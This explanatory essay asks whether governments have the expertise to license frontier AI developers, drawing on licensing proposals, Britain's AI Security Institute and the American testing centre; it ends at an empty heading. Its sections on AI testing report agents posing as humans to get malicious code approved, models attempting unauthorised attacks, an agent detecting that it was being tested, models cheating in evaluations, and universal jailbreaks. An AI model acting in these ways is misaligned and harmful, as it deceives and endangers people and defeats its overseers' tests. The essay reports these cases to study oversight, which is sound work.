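# Whether governments have the technical expertise to certify who is responsible enough to build advanced AI

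## What a licence to build advanced AI would ask a government to judge

Under proposals to license advanced AI, a company would need a government's permission before it trained or released the most capable models. Licensing would apply to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts their number in the United States at five to ten, and the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Supporters of licensing fear that such systems could help someone make a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, and that fines afterwards would come too late.

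A licence permits something that would otherwise be illegal. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article by lawyers and computer scientists, most of them at Stanford, distinguishes licensing from registration. A firm that registers files its details so that the government can monitor an activity, whereas a licensing office has to study each application and may refuse it. American regulators license commercial nuclear reactors and vaccines this way. An AI licensing office would therefore need grounds for accepting one company and rejecting another, and much of the argument over licensing is about whether any public body could have them.

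### The developer and the model

An "AI licence" can mean either of two kinds of permission. A developer licence lets an organisation build advanced AI; the state grants it after judging the organisation and can take it away. Model approval lets a company train or release one particular model after the state has judged that model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) notes only in a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the entity. The distinction matters because the same company could qualify for one permission and be refused the other.

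Harrow and Tern are two invented AI firms. Harrow is careful: it vets its staff, logs near misses, secures the files that hold its trained models and reports problems to the regulator early. Yet its newest model can guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent, and a persistent user can get around its safeguards. At Tern, contractors share passwords, nobody has replaced the head of safety who left in the spring, and the firm answered an inspector's last letter evasively. But its model has limited abilities. It is poor at chemistry and worse at hacking, and it endangers nobody.

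An office that only approves models would stop Harrow's model and pass Tern's, while an office that only licenses developers would license Harrow and refuse Tern. Each office would have done its job correctly and still left a risk in place. Tern's next model may be much stronger, and a thief could copy it before any release test. Harrow's licence does nothing about the model already on its servers, except that a company like Harrow will probably find the danger itself and report it. The best reason to license developers is therefore a prediction about how people in a company will behave.

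Model approval usually borrows from how governments approve medicines. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on them. They conclude that simply transferring the scheme to frontier AI would be a poor fit for its risks.

### Five parts of "responsible enough"

The conditions in the various proposals fall roughly into five groups. The first is technical competence, meaning whether the company's own staff can measure what their model can do and build safeguards that hold. An examiner could compare the company's past evaluations (its tests of capabilities and safeguards) with what outsiders later discovered. But Smith (2024) points out in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that even the leading developers find safety problems and new capabilities after they have released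 a model, so a late discovery does not prove incompetence. The examiner therefore has to know what good work in the field normally looks like, including what it tends to miss.

A government would also have to judge a company's management and safety practice. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a licence to develop could depend on registers of safety incidents and on a risk assessment before each new training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. A company can produce all of these on paper in a few weeks. A better test would be to follow one logged incident through the organisation and see whether anything changed as a result, or to ask who has the power to halt a training run and whether that person has ever used it.

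Security means protecting models and algorithmic secrets from hackers, foreign states and the company's own employees. Smith's list includes access controls, programmes against insider threats, and hardware-level protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Governments probably already know this part best of the five, since they employ people to attack and defend networks.

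Candour towards the regulator means that the company promptly reports everything it finds, including what it would prefer to keep quiet. Much of what an examiner learns about the other parts comes from the company, so a firm that is not candid makes that evidence unreliable too. A new applicant has little record to judge by, a problem American regulators already face when they assess a new airline's "compliance disposition", or demonstrated willingness to follow the rules.

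Finally, the government would have to judge the company's finances. A company about to run out of money has a strong reason to release a model early and to cut the staff who would have objected. An accountant can judge this part without technical knowledge of AI.

A licence is a single yes-or-no decision, but a company can do well on some of the five parts and badly on others. It might have superb engineers and an evasive legal department, or excellent security and only six months of cash. An office could set a minimum for each part, so that strength in one never excuses failure in another, or it could weigh the parts against each other case by case. Minimums are easier to defend in court, while weighing gives the office more discretion but also makes its decisions easier for applicants to dispute.

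### The expertise behind a decision

A government licensing office would need at least five kinds of expertise in AI, and having one does not guarantee the others.

A licence needs a written standard that lawyers can enforce and engineers can meet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology produced a framework for managing AI risk before most of the licensing proposals appeared, and it did not have to examine any companies to write it. Running tests is different work that requires machine-learning engineers who can find out what a model is able to do, specialists in fields such as biology who can tell a useful answer from a merely plausible one, a lot of computing power, and access to the model. Someone can be excellent at this testing and still may have no view on how much risk is acceptable.

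Most of the evidence in an application will come from the developer, and assessing it takes different skills from running experiments. The reviewer has to notice which tests are missing, whether the model had enough attempts and the right tools, and whether its safeguards were on during testing. A team that is good at its own experiments can still take a company's report on trust. Judging an organisation takes an inspector's skill at interviewing staff, examining records and sensing when a written procedure isn't followed. Experienced bank examiners have this skill but may know nothing about machine learning.

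Whoever decides on the licence has to weigh conflicting findings, refuse a rich and popular applicant if necessary, and give reasons that survive an appeal. Legal authority and independence matter more for this than technical depth. The authority and the technical expertise can be held by different bodies, such as a minister's office and a laboratory.

In a January 2024 survey of possible homes for an American licensing office, Smith found that these abilities were spread across different institutions and that no single agency was a good fit. The Department of Commerce had experience with export controls and was beginning to organise tests of AI models. The Department of Energy had the national laboratories, large computers and long experience handling nuclear secrets. Smith thought machine-learning expertise was mostly in industry and universities, and that contractors could fill the gap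 for a time, but the office would eventually need its own technical staff.

Anderljung and colleagues warn that when a regulator knows much less than the firms it regulates, the result can be regulatory capture, in which the regulator's judgement bends towards those firms' interests. Their remedies include independent experts, rotation of posts inside the agency, and a waiting period before a former regulator may work for a regulated company. The waiting period also makes a government job less attractive to the engineers the agency most needs, a drawback they do not discuss.

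### The proposals, from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should set up "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to withdraw licences. *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, the Brookings piece that quotes him, argues that licensing alone would not be enough to oversee large language models, especially if it covered only efforts above such a scale.

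Later that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an independent oversight body. As Guha and colleagues describe it, a company would need a licence from this body to deploy a sophisticated general-purpose model or to use AI in a high-risk setting. The company would have to provide information about its models, submit to audits, and run programmes for risk management, data governance, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting. The framework mixes the two kinds of permission, because the licence would go to a company but most of its conditions concern how the company handles particular models.

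Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, distinguished more carefully between licensing deployment and licensing development. Their main idea was a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, which the developer would keep only while it met safety standards. They added that a licence to develop might also be necessary, because someone could steal a model before its release, companies use unreleased models internally, and some models may never go on sale. Their precedents for control at this stage included the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States and the federal programme that governs who may hold dangerous pathogens. They also wrote that only the riskiest activities warranted licensing, and that in 2023 nobody had a robust set of evaluations for applying the standards.

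Smith went further and outlined separate licences for the data centre, for training and for deployment. In his example, Microsoft would get a licence for its data centre, OpenAI would get one to train a model there, and OpenAI would apply for another before customers could use the model.

The most sweeping American proposal is the framework for a National AI Charter Act, which Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, released on 1 October 2026. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business. Her office, in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), says the system is modelled on the national bank charter, with its continuous supervision, and on the testing that the government requires for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons.

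*Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a proposal under which any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. A new National AI Charter Authority would charter smaller companies, supervise compliance and manage federal testing. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. Executives would certify safety and compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury, and each company would have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board. High-risk systems would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

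This proposal combines a developer licence with model approval, so the new authority would need every kind of expertise described above. For the largest companies, the decision would belong to a legislature, which has the authority to make it but no examiners. Some of the tests are also much harder to apply than they sound. In *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), Jayapal said the system would ban models with catastrophic risks, including any scenario in which AI could facilitate crime. Almost any capable language model could help someone write a more convincing scam letter, so examiners would have to either reject nearly every such model or invent a narrower standard. Broadband Breakfast notes that the framework also leaves "AI company" undefined.

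No American statute licensing AI developers appears to have passed by early December 2026. Nobody had introduced Jayapal's framework as a bill by late November. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The separate FRONTIER Act, under which independent verification organisations would review developers, was waiting for a committee hearing.

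### The case that licensing cannot work

Guha and colleagues give the fullest version of the objection, and it rests on several premises that need separate answers.

One objection is that a standard would be hard to set. A test before release works best when it copies the conditions of use, as a crash test copies a common kind of collision. But developers build general-purpose models without a particular task in mind, and customers find uses for them later, so the examiner doesn't know which conditions to copy. This objection is persuasive for qualities such as accuracy or fairness, which depend on who uses the system and for what. It is weaker for the most serious dangers, because a tester can find out whether a model gives working help with a nerve agent without knowing which businesses will buy it. Such tests may still be unreliable, since Smith described the science of AI evaluation in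 early 2024 as being in its infancy.

Guha and colleagues also assume that a licensed model will keep changing. Developers update models constantly, and an update can change a model's behaviour or open a new weakness. The licensing office must decide which changes are large enough to require a new application. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, has started to let makers of AI devices describe certain updates in advance, so that one approval covers them. Guha and colleagues doubt that this approach would work for frontier models, which lack the narrow purpose of a medical device.

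A licensing office would need people to define the criteria, approve applications, watch for violations and revoke licences. Guha and colleagues see serious difficulty in hiring, training and keeping them, but they also cite evidence that an agency can build this kind of knowledge for narrow products over decades. The FDA approved its first AI-enabled device in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short version of the same argument, Stanford HAI says it would take months, if not years, to establish an agency, eligibility criteria and testing standards. A government could shorten that delay with more funding and better pay.

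The remaining premises have little to do with examiners. As training methods improve, small models match the performance of older large ones, so more systems may warrant a licence than the office can handle. Developers can evade the rule, especially from abroad. Compliance is expensive, which favours large incumbents. Guha and colleagues cite medicines, where one study estimated the median cost of bringing a new product to market at $1.141 billion.

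Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that malicious developers would simply not apply for a licence, so the state would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. But the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard took 44 times less computing power in 2019 than in 2012, and they estimated that Falcon, then one of the best openly available language models, cost less than $1 million to train, on 384 chips over two months. The state would therefore have to monitor smaller and smaller computers in more and more countries. They concluded that licensing would delay such developers by a few years at most, and would meanwhile concentrate power in a handful of companies.

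Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against a licence meant to keep a given capability out of circulation for good. It is weaker against a licence meant to supervise whoever is at the frontier, because the newest capabilities appear first in a few very expensive projects, which are hard to hide. A few years of warning about each new capability might be worth having. The two halves of their case are also in some tension, since a rule that anyone can ignore would do little to protect incumbents. Both could still hold if small law-abiding firms bore the cost of compliance while criminals and foreign laboratories did not. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to licensing however competent the examiners were.

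### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer a way round part of this. They would have the law apply to large AI developers as organisations, and would make the properties of individual models matter much less. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. (Ball later joined the White House science office; the paper predates that.)

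They object to deciding what to regulate by a model's training compute, the number of calculations used to make it. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. Training compute is also awkward to count. A regulator would have to decide whether a failed run that restarts halfway counts twice, and whether to include the computing used to generate artificial training data. A company's spending is easier to observe and changes more slowly.

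They compare banks with medicines. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker seldom does anything that makes it more dangerous. A bank's products can turn risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so American law supervises the bank. Frontier AI seems to them more like banking. A developer can let an algorithmic secret leak, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly remove an internal check, and a test of its current model would reveal none of these.

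Under the scheme, a developer would report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in all its systems, and again when it made a decision likely to raise the risk substantially, whatever it called the result. This answers the premise about updates, because nobody would have to settle whether version 5.1 was a new model. The scheme also eases the worry about volume, because a limited staff would deal with perhaps ten companies rather than hundreds of models.

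Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that detecting new capabilities and measuring the risks remain as hard as before, so the premise about standards still holds. Proliferation also remains a problem, and they say they have no very good answer for dangerous models built well behind the frontier, outside the large companies. They do not endorse a licence. They describe a range of possible duties, from simple disclosure to operating licences and constant inspection like those for nuclear power, and say they might disagree with each other about how far to go.

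Their proposal changes the kind of expertise a government needs more than it reduces the amount. An office that supervises companies needs fewer model tests, but it must have people who can judge management, security and candour. Some of the evidence will be technical reports, so it also needs people who can read those critically. In the invented case, such an office would catch Tern quickly. Whether it caught the danger in Harrow's model would depend on Harrow's own tests and on having staff who could tell whether those tests were any good.

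## Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests the most capable AI models, often before the public can use them. Britain had no such body before 2023. AISI's record is probably the best evidence so far on whether a state can learn to examine frontier models, and how long that takes.

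### From taskforce to institute

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, which ministers set up in 2023 with £100 million. On 26 October that year, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, confirmed that Britain would establish an AI Safety Institute. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the institute would examine and test new types of AI so that the government understood what each new model could do. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

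The AI Security Institute (AISI) recruited quickly. Between October 2023 and early February 2024 it took on 23 researchers, hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and began testing models before their release, according to its progress reports. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, where many of the people it wanted to hire already lived. In mid-2026 it reported more than 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million a year, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. That annual budget is almost six times that of the American testing centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but less than the cost of building one frontier system, based on Ball and Ramakrishnan's figures.

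Many of AISI's senior people came from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Adam Beaumont, interim director until 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. AISI therefore has staff who know how AI laboratories work and staff who know what foreign governments and criminals attempt. But its testers are often former colleagues of the people whose models they test, which raises concerns about regulatory capture, although AISI does not grant approvals.

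Normal government employment rules make this kind of hiring harder. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* lists public-sector pay, rigid promotion structures and slow security clearance among the obstacles. Clearance requirements can keep experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing technical knowledge in classified settings. This is a serious problem for the institute, whose advantage over private testers is supposed to be its access to secret information about threats.

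Even with staff and money, AISI spent two years building the software and infrastructure on which it runs its tests. In June 2026 it published parts of these as an "Engineering Playbook" for others to copy. Another government could now start from what AISI published, though it would still have to find the engineers.

### How a pre-release test works

No law entitles AISI to see an unreleased model, so developers give it access under voluntary arrangements. Some of these are written, such as the new research memorandum with Google DeepMind that AISI announced in December 2025 and the partnership with Microsoft that it announced in May 2026. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, is the fullest public description of how it tests models. Parts of it describe AISI's aims at the time, and the practice has presumably changed since.

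The institute's staff do most of their work before a model arrives. They design the tests, choose which people or older models to compare it with, and draft the report, including the kind of headline statement they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers review all of this in advance, because a company about to launch a product will not wait for testers to settle their methods. Each developer and each exercise gets a code name, and only people on a named list know the details.

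AISI says good testing requires the developer to supply both the version of the model that customers will use and a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Testers also need to be able to switch the other safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a particular task. Without this access, they can't tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or has it but refuses to use it. AISI also asks to talk regularly with the engineers who know the model best and to see the developer's test results, so it can compare them with its own.

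AISI planned three levels of effort:

| Level | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many subjects | A few days; 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Manual attempts to draw out abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some work by outside experts | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert testing, and sometimes trials with human volunteers | Several weeks |

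A surprising or worrying result at one level of testing leads AISI to the next. The tests cover chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, a model's ability to act on its own for long periods, effects on people such as manipulation, and the strength of the safeguards. In the automated tests, a second AI model marks written answers against a scheme that specialists wrote, and AISI checks its marking against that of human experts. In hacking tests, the model often has to break into a computer system and find a piece of hidden text, which makes scoring easy. The trials with volunteers are slower. They measure how much better people with an AI model do than people with only ordinary tools, such as internet search, at a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one.

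AISI gives the results to the developer, ideally before release, so that the developer can fix weaknesses. It also briefs ministers and publishes some of its findings, but it withholds part of its methods and asks companies not to log its tests, because a company that knew the questions could prepare its model for them. In 2024 AISI was still working out how to tell a developer about findings related to national security.

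If a developer disagrees with a finding, its engineers can dispute it with AISI's engineers. AISI described no procedure for settling such disputes, and because it grants no approval, the developer has no decision to appeal. The developer can fix the problem, release the model anyway, or decide not to submit its next model.

### How good the testers are

Some of the best evidence comes from hacking tests, which can have unambiguous outcomes. AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model starts with a foothold and must complete a long chain of steps by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* records that in December 2025 AISI still found that frontier models struggled with realistic challenges of this sort. By April 2026 AISI was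 reporting a significant improvement from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the simulations.

The May results, reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), were higher still. Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a 7-step attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI had therefore built a test that was too hard for every model in the winter and could detect their improvement in the spring. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because a gap of three successes could easily be luck. The ranges also lack the defences of a well-protected company, and AISI said its evidence did not show how models would perform against one.

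AISI's forecasts held up less well than its measurements. It tracks the longest hacking tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for an 80% success rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too, completing nearly all of the longest tasks in the test set, which could no longer measure them properly. A licensing office that wrote a threshold into its rules in November would have needed a new threshold and harder tests by May.

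Attacks on safeguards provide another kind of evidence. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's refusals, for every system it tested. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's specialists needed rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of a model and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. That time is more useful to a regulator than whether a jailbreak was found, because a test that every applicant fails cannot distinguish careful applicants from careless ones.

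Developers have acknowledged this work in their system cards, which report how they tested a model. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered, but none that the American centre had. A company has little reason to exaggerate the flaws an outsider found in its product, so this is fairly strong evidence that AISI finds flaws the developers' own staff miss.

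AISI's July 2026 tests are harder to judge. During a routine hacking evaluation, AISI gave AI agents (models that can carry out a series of actions on their own) access to the internet, because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began to act against real people and organisations. The Indian Express reported that in the worst case an agent, without being asked to, invented online identities and posed as a human to get a person to approve malicious code it had written. The attempts failed, and AISI stopped the runs and published an account in early August.

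AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by 1 October it had tightened control of internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of tests and reconsidered their design, and was resuming most of the work. It had also built a new test from the problem. In simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than the company's earlier models. The staff were open about the dangerous tendency they had discovered, but they discovered it by exposing strangers to it, and the need to add real-time monitoring afterwards suggests that they had not been watching the tests closely enough. Several AI companies had similar accidents in 2026, so AISI was no worse than the industry in this respect, but a body that certified other people's precautions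 would need to be better.

### Access that depends on goodwill

This work depends on access to the models. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out. Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access. Three weeks later, news outlets reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were withholding further models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* cites Politico's account that the White House had asked both companies to wait until American officials had tested the models; neither company confirmed this to ITPro.

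AISI regained access in October after weeks of work. In a speech quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said officials had talked to the American government and the developers at a meeting in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. He said AISI was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how lasting this access was, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

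AISI's skills did not change between August and September, but during those weeks they were of little use on the models it could not obtain. A law could require any company selling in Britain to submit its models, but Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so a company might respond by launching elsewhere first. An American licensing office would have much more leverage because most of the companies are in its jurisdiction.

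### What a model test cannot establish

Even with full access, a test is better at showing that a danger exists than at ruling it out. A model that completes a simulated attack has the ability, but one that fails may have done so because the testers prompted it badly, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too soon. AISI wrote in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out everything a determined attacker might. Chance can also hide an ability, since a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time.

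Spending more on tests reduces this uncertainty but may never remove it. The hacking results above came from tests that limited how much text a model could process on each task, and AISI has found that raising such limits changes both what models can do and how fast they appear to improve. In July 2026 it warned that lower-budget tests could lead policymakers to underestimate a model, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (quoted in MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). This complicates the three-level scheme, in which results from the least expensive tests determine whether anyone runs the more expensive ones. AISI listed the risk that a light test would wrongly clear a model as an open scientific question.

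Evaluators cannot directly test some dangers, such as whether a model could help someone make a real pathogen, so they use harmless substitutes and have to judge how closely these match the real task. The UK government presented AISI's first trends report as a record of what systems do in controlled tests, not as an assessment of current real-world risks.

Models can also notice that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sealed environment on its own research platform. Despite the precautions AISI's staff had taken, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment shows that an agent can collect clues that it is being tested, but not whether it would then behave differently. A change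 in behaviour would be worrying because a model that behaved well only during tests would pass them. Yoshua Bengio and other experts warned in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities might go unnoticed before release.

Cheating distorts results in the opposite direction, since a model that gets the answer by a shortcut may look more capable than it is. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. To address this, evaluators can read the record of what a model did as well as its score, and AISI has published software to help them follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the full record. Reading these records takes time, and they get longer as agents work for longer.

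Model tests can miss problems with the developer itself, as they would have at Tern, the careless firm in the invented example. AISI does see a little of how companies work. It has tried to defeat the internal systems that frontier developers use to monitor their own models, and it has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on security. Its staff presumably also learn something about a company's candour from how readily it shares its own results and how quickly it fixes the problems they find. But AISI does not inspect management or finances, and companies are not required to open their records to it.

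AISI recognises that testing a finished model comes late. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), dated 12 October, said that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks were now appearing during development. AISI proposed to work with companies on better practices, which might later become formal standards. Governments are also developing shared practices internationally. A network of ten members, including the United States, Japan and the European Union, completed its first shared guidance on testing in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

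### No power to refuse

In 2024 AISI judged the science "too nascent" for its tests to serve as certification, by which it meant a confident assurance that a system was safe. Its tests have since become much harder, but models have also become better at passing them, cheating on them and recognising when they are being tested. AISI has not claimed that it can now give such an assurance.

It could probably support a narrower decision. A finding that a model can complete a 32-step attack, or that an outsider can defeat its safeguards in an afternoon, is solid enough to justify refusing or delaying a release. Approval would be harder to justify, because it would rest on testers having looked for dangers and not found them. An office could address this by approving a model only against stated tests and for a limited time, without promising that it was safe.

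Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* reports that AISI "does not approve or ban AI models", and in its October guidance AISI said it had no wish to impose requirements on developers. Its influence comes instead through ministers, the National Cyber Security Centre and companies' desire to find flaws before their customers do. Its lack of formal power may well be part of why companies cooperate. A firm that shows AISI a version of its model without safeguards might be more guarded if AISI could block the launch.

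The government plans some new legal duties. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that ministers intend to amend a cyber security bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and to ensure that they can be properly reviewed. The state would then learn more about what had already gone wrong. If AISI found a grave weakness in a model the day before its launch, it could warn the developer and inform the prime minister's office, but it could not order the developer to delay the launch.

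## The American testing centre and the release decisions of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the American government forced one company to withdraw two frontier models and persuaded another to hold back a third. The British government could not have done this. The United States has its own public body for testing such models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But officials outside CAISI made these decisions, and its tests seem to have had little effect on them.

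### A small centre in the Commerce Department

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency inside the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. President Trump had told the executive branch to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents (MeriTalk, 2026).

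Like AISI, CAISI sees unreleased models only because companies agree to show them. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The companies also supply versions with weaker safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. On paper, this is close to the access AISI asks for. Also in May, the Department of Commerce removed details of the three new agreements from its website, and Transformer reported that it gave no explanation.

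CAISI's staff have a good reputation. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, was its head of AI safety in July 2026. But the staff is small. AISI has more than three times as many people, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen.

Reports of CAISI's budget differ because only some count a loan. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives $10 million a year, the amount Congress appropriates. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026 because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. The Associated Press therefore puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, a smaller share than Transformer's comparison implies. Unless Congress acts, CAISI's budget will return to $10 million a year when the loan runs out.

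Outsiders have little evidence for judging CAISI's work. It has published assessments of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But it has revealed little about its methods, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes. The system cards that credit AISI do not mention CAISI. This counts against CAISI but is not conclusive, because companies would probably leave out anything it had found in a classified setting.

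### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 CAISI appointed Collin Burns, a well-regarded former researcher at Anthropic, as its director. The White House removed him four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had only then realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Department of Defense had been in a legal fight with the company since February and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". Transformer attributes the removal partly to hostility towards Anthropic. The removal does not seem to have followed from a general rule against appointing former employees of AI companies, which a government could reasonably adopt to prevent regulatory capture.

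Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science, took over as director of the centre and resigned in July after three months. The administration did not say why. An official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head as well and still held both jobs in November.

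In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a scheme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, and named Commerce among the participants but not CAISI. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI could not publish its assessments.

The Associated Press reported in November that a White House office had recently asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally. This is less certain than the changes of director, because the story relies on two anonymous former officials and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. Critics told the AP that political staff might alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen,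 and outsiders would struggle to detect interference with findings while CAISI publishes nothing.

### The order of 2 June

Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and the White House began drafting an executive order in response. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House was ready to sign an order in late May and had invited the heads of AI companies, but abruptly postponed the signing. An earlier draft would have asked developers for 90 days of access to a model before its release. The version Trump signed on 2 June asked for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

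Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the signals intelligence agency) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners", outside organisations that get it early to strengthen their defences. The government and the developer choose those partners together, and every step is voluntary for the developer.

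The order does not mention CAISI. It lists the secretary of commerce, acting through NIST's director, only among the officials the others must consult. The NSA is a sensible choice for a test of hacking, since it employs some of the government's best hackers. But the order sets up no comparable process for biological or chemical weapons, and the NSA has no obvious expertise in either.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. It also objects that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The administration can defend itself better on the first point, because the NSA, like AISI, has good reason to hide its tests from the companies. The criteria for trusted partners do not need to be secret, and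 early access to a leading model is commercially valuable.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. But this disclaimer applies only to that section. Trump expressly preserved the powers that agencies already had under other laws, and the Department of Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

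### Eighteen days of export controls

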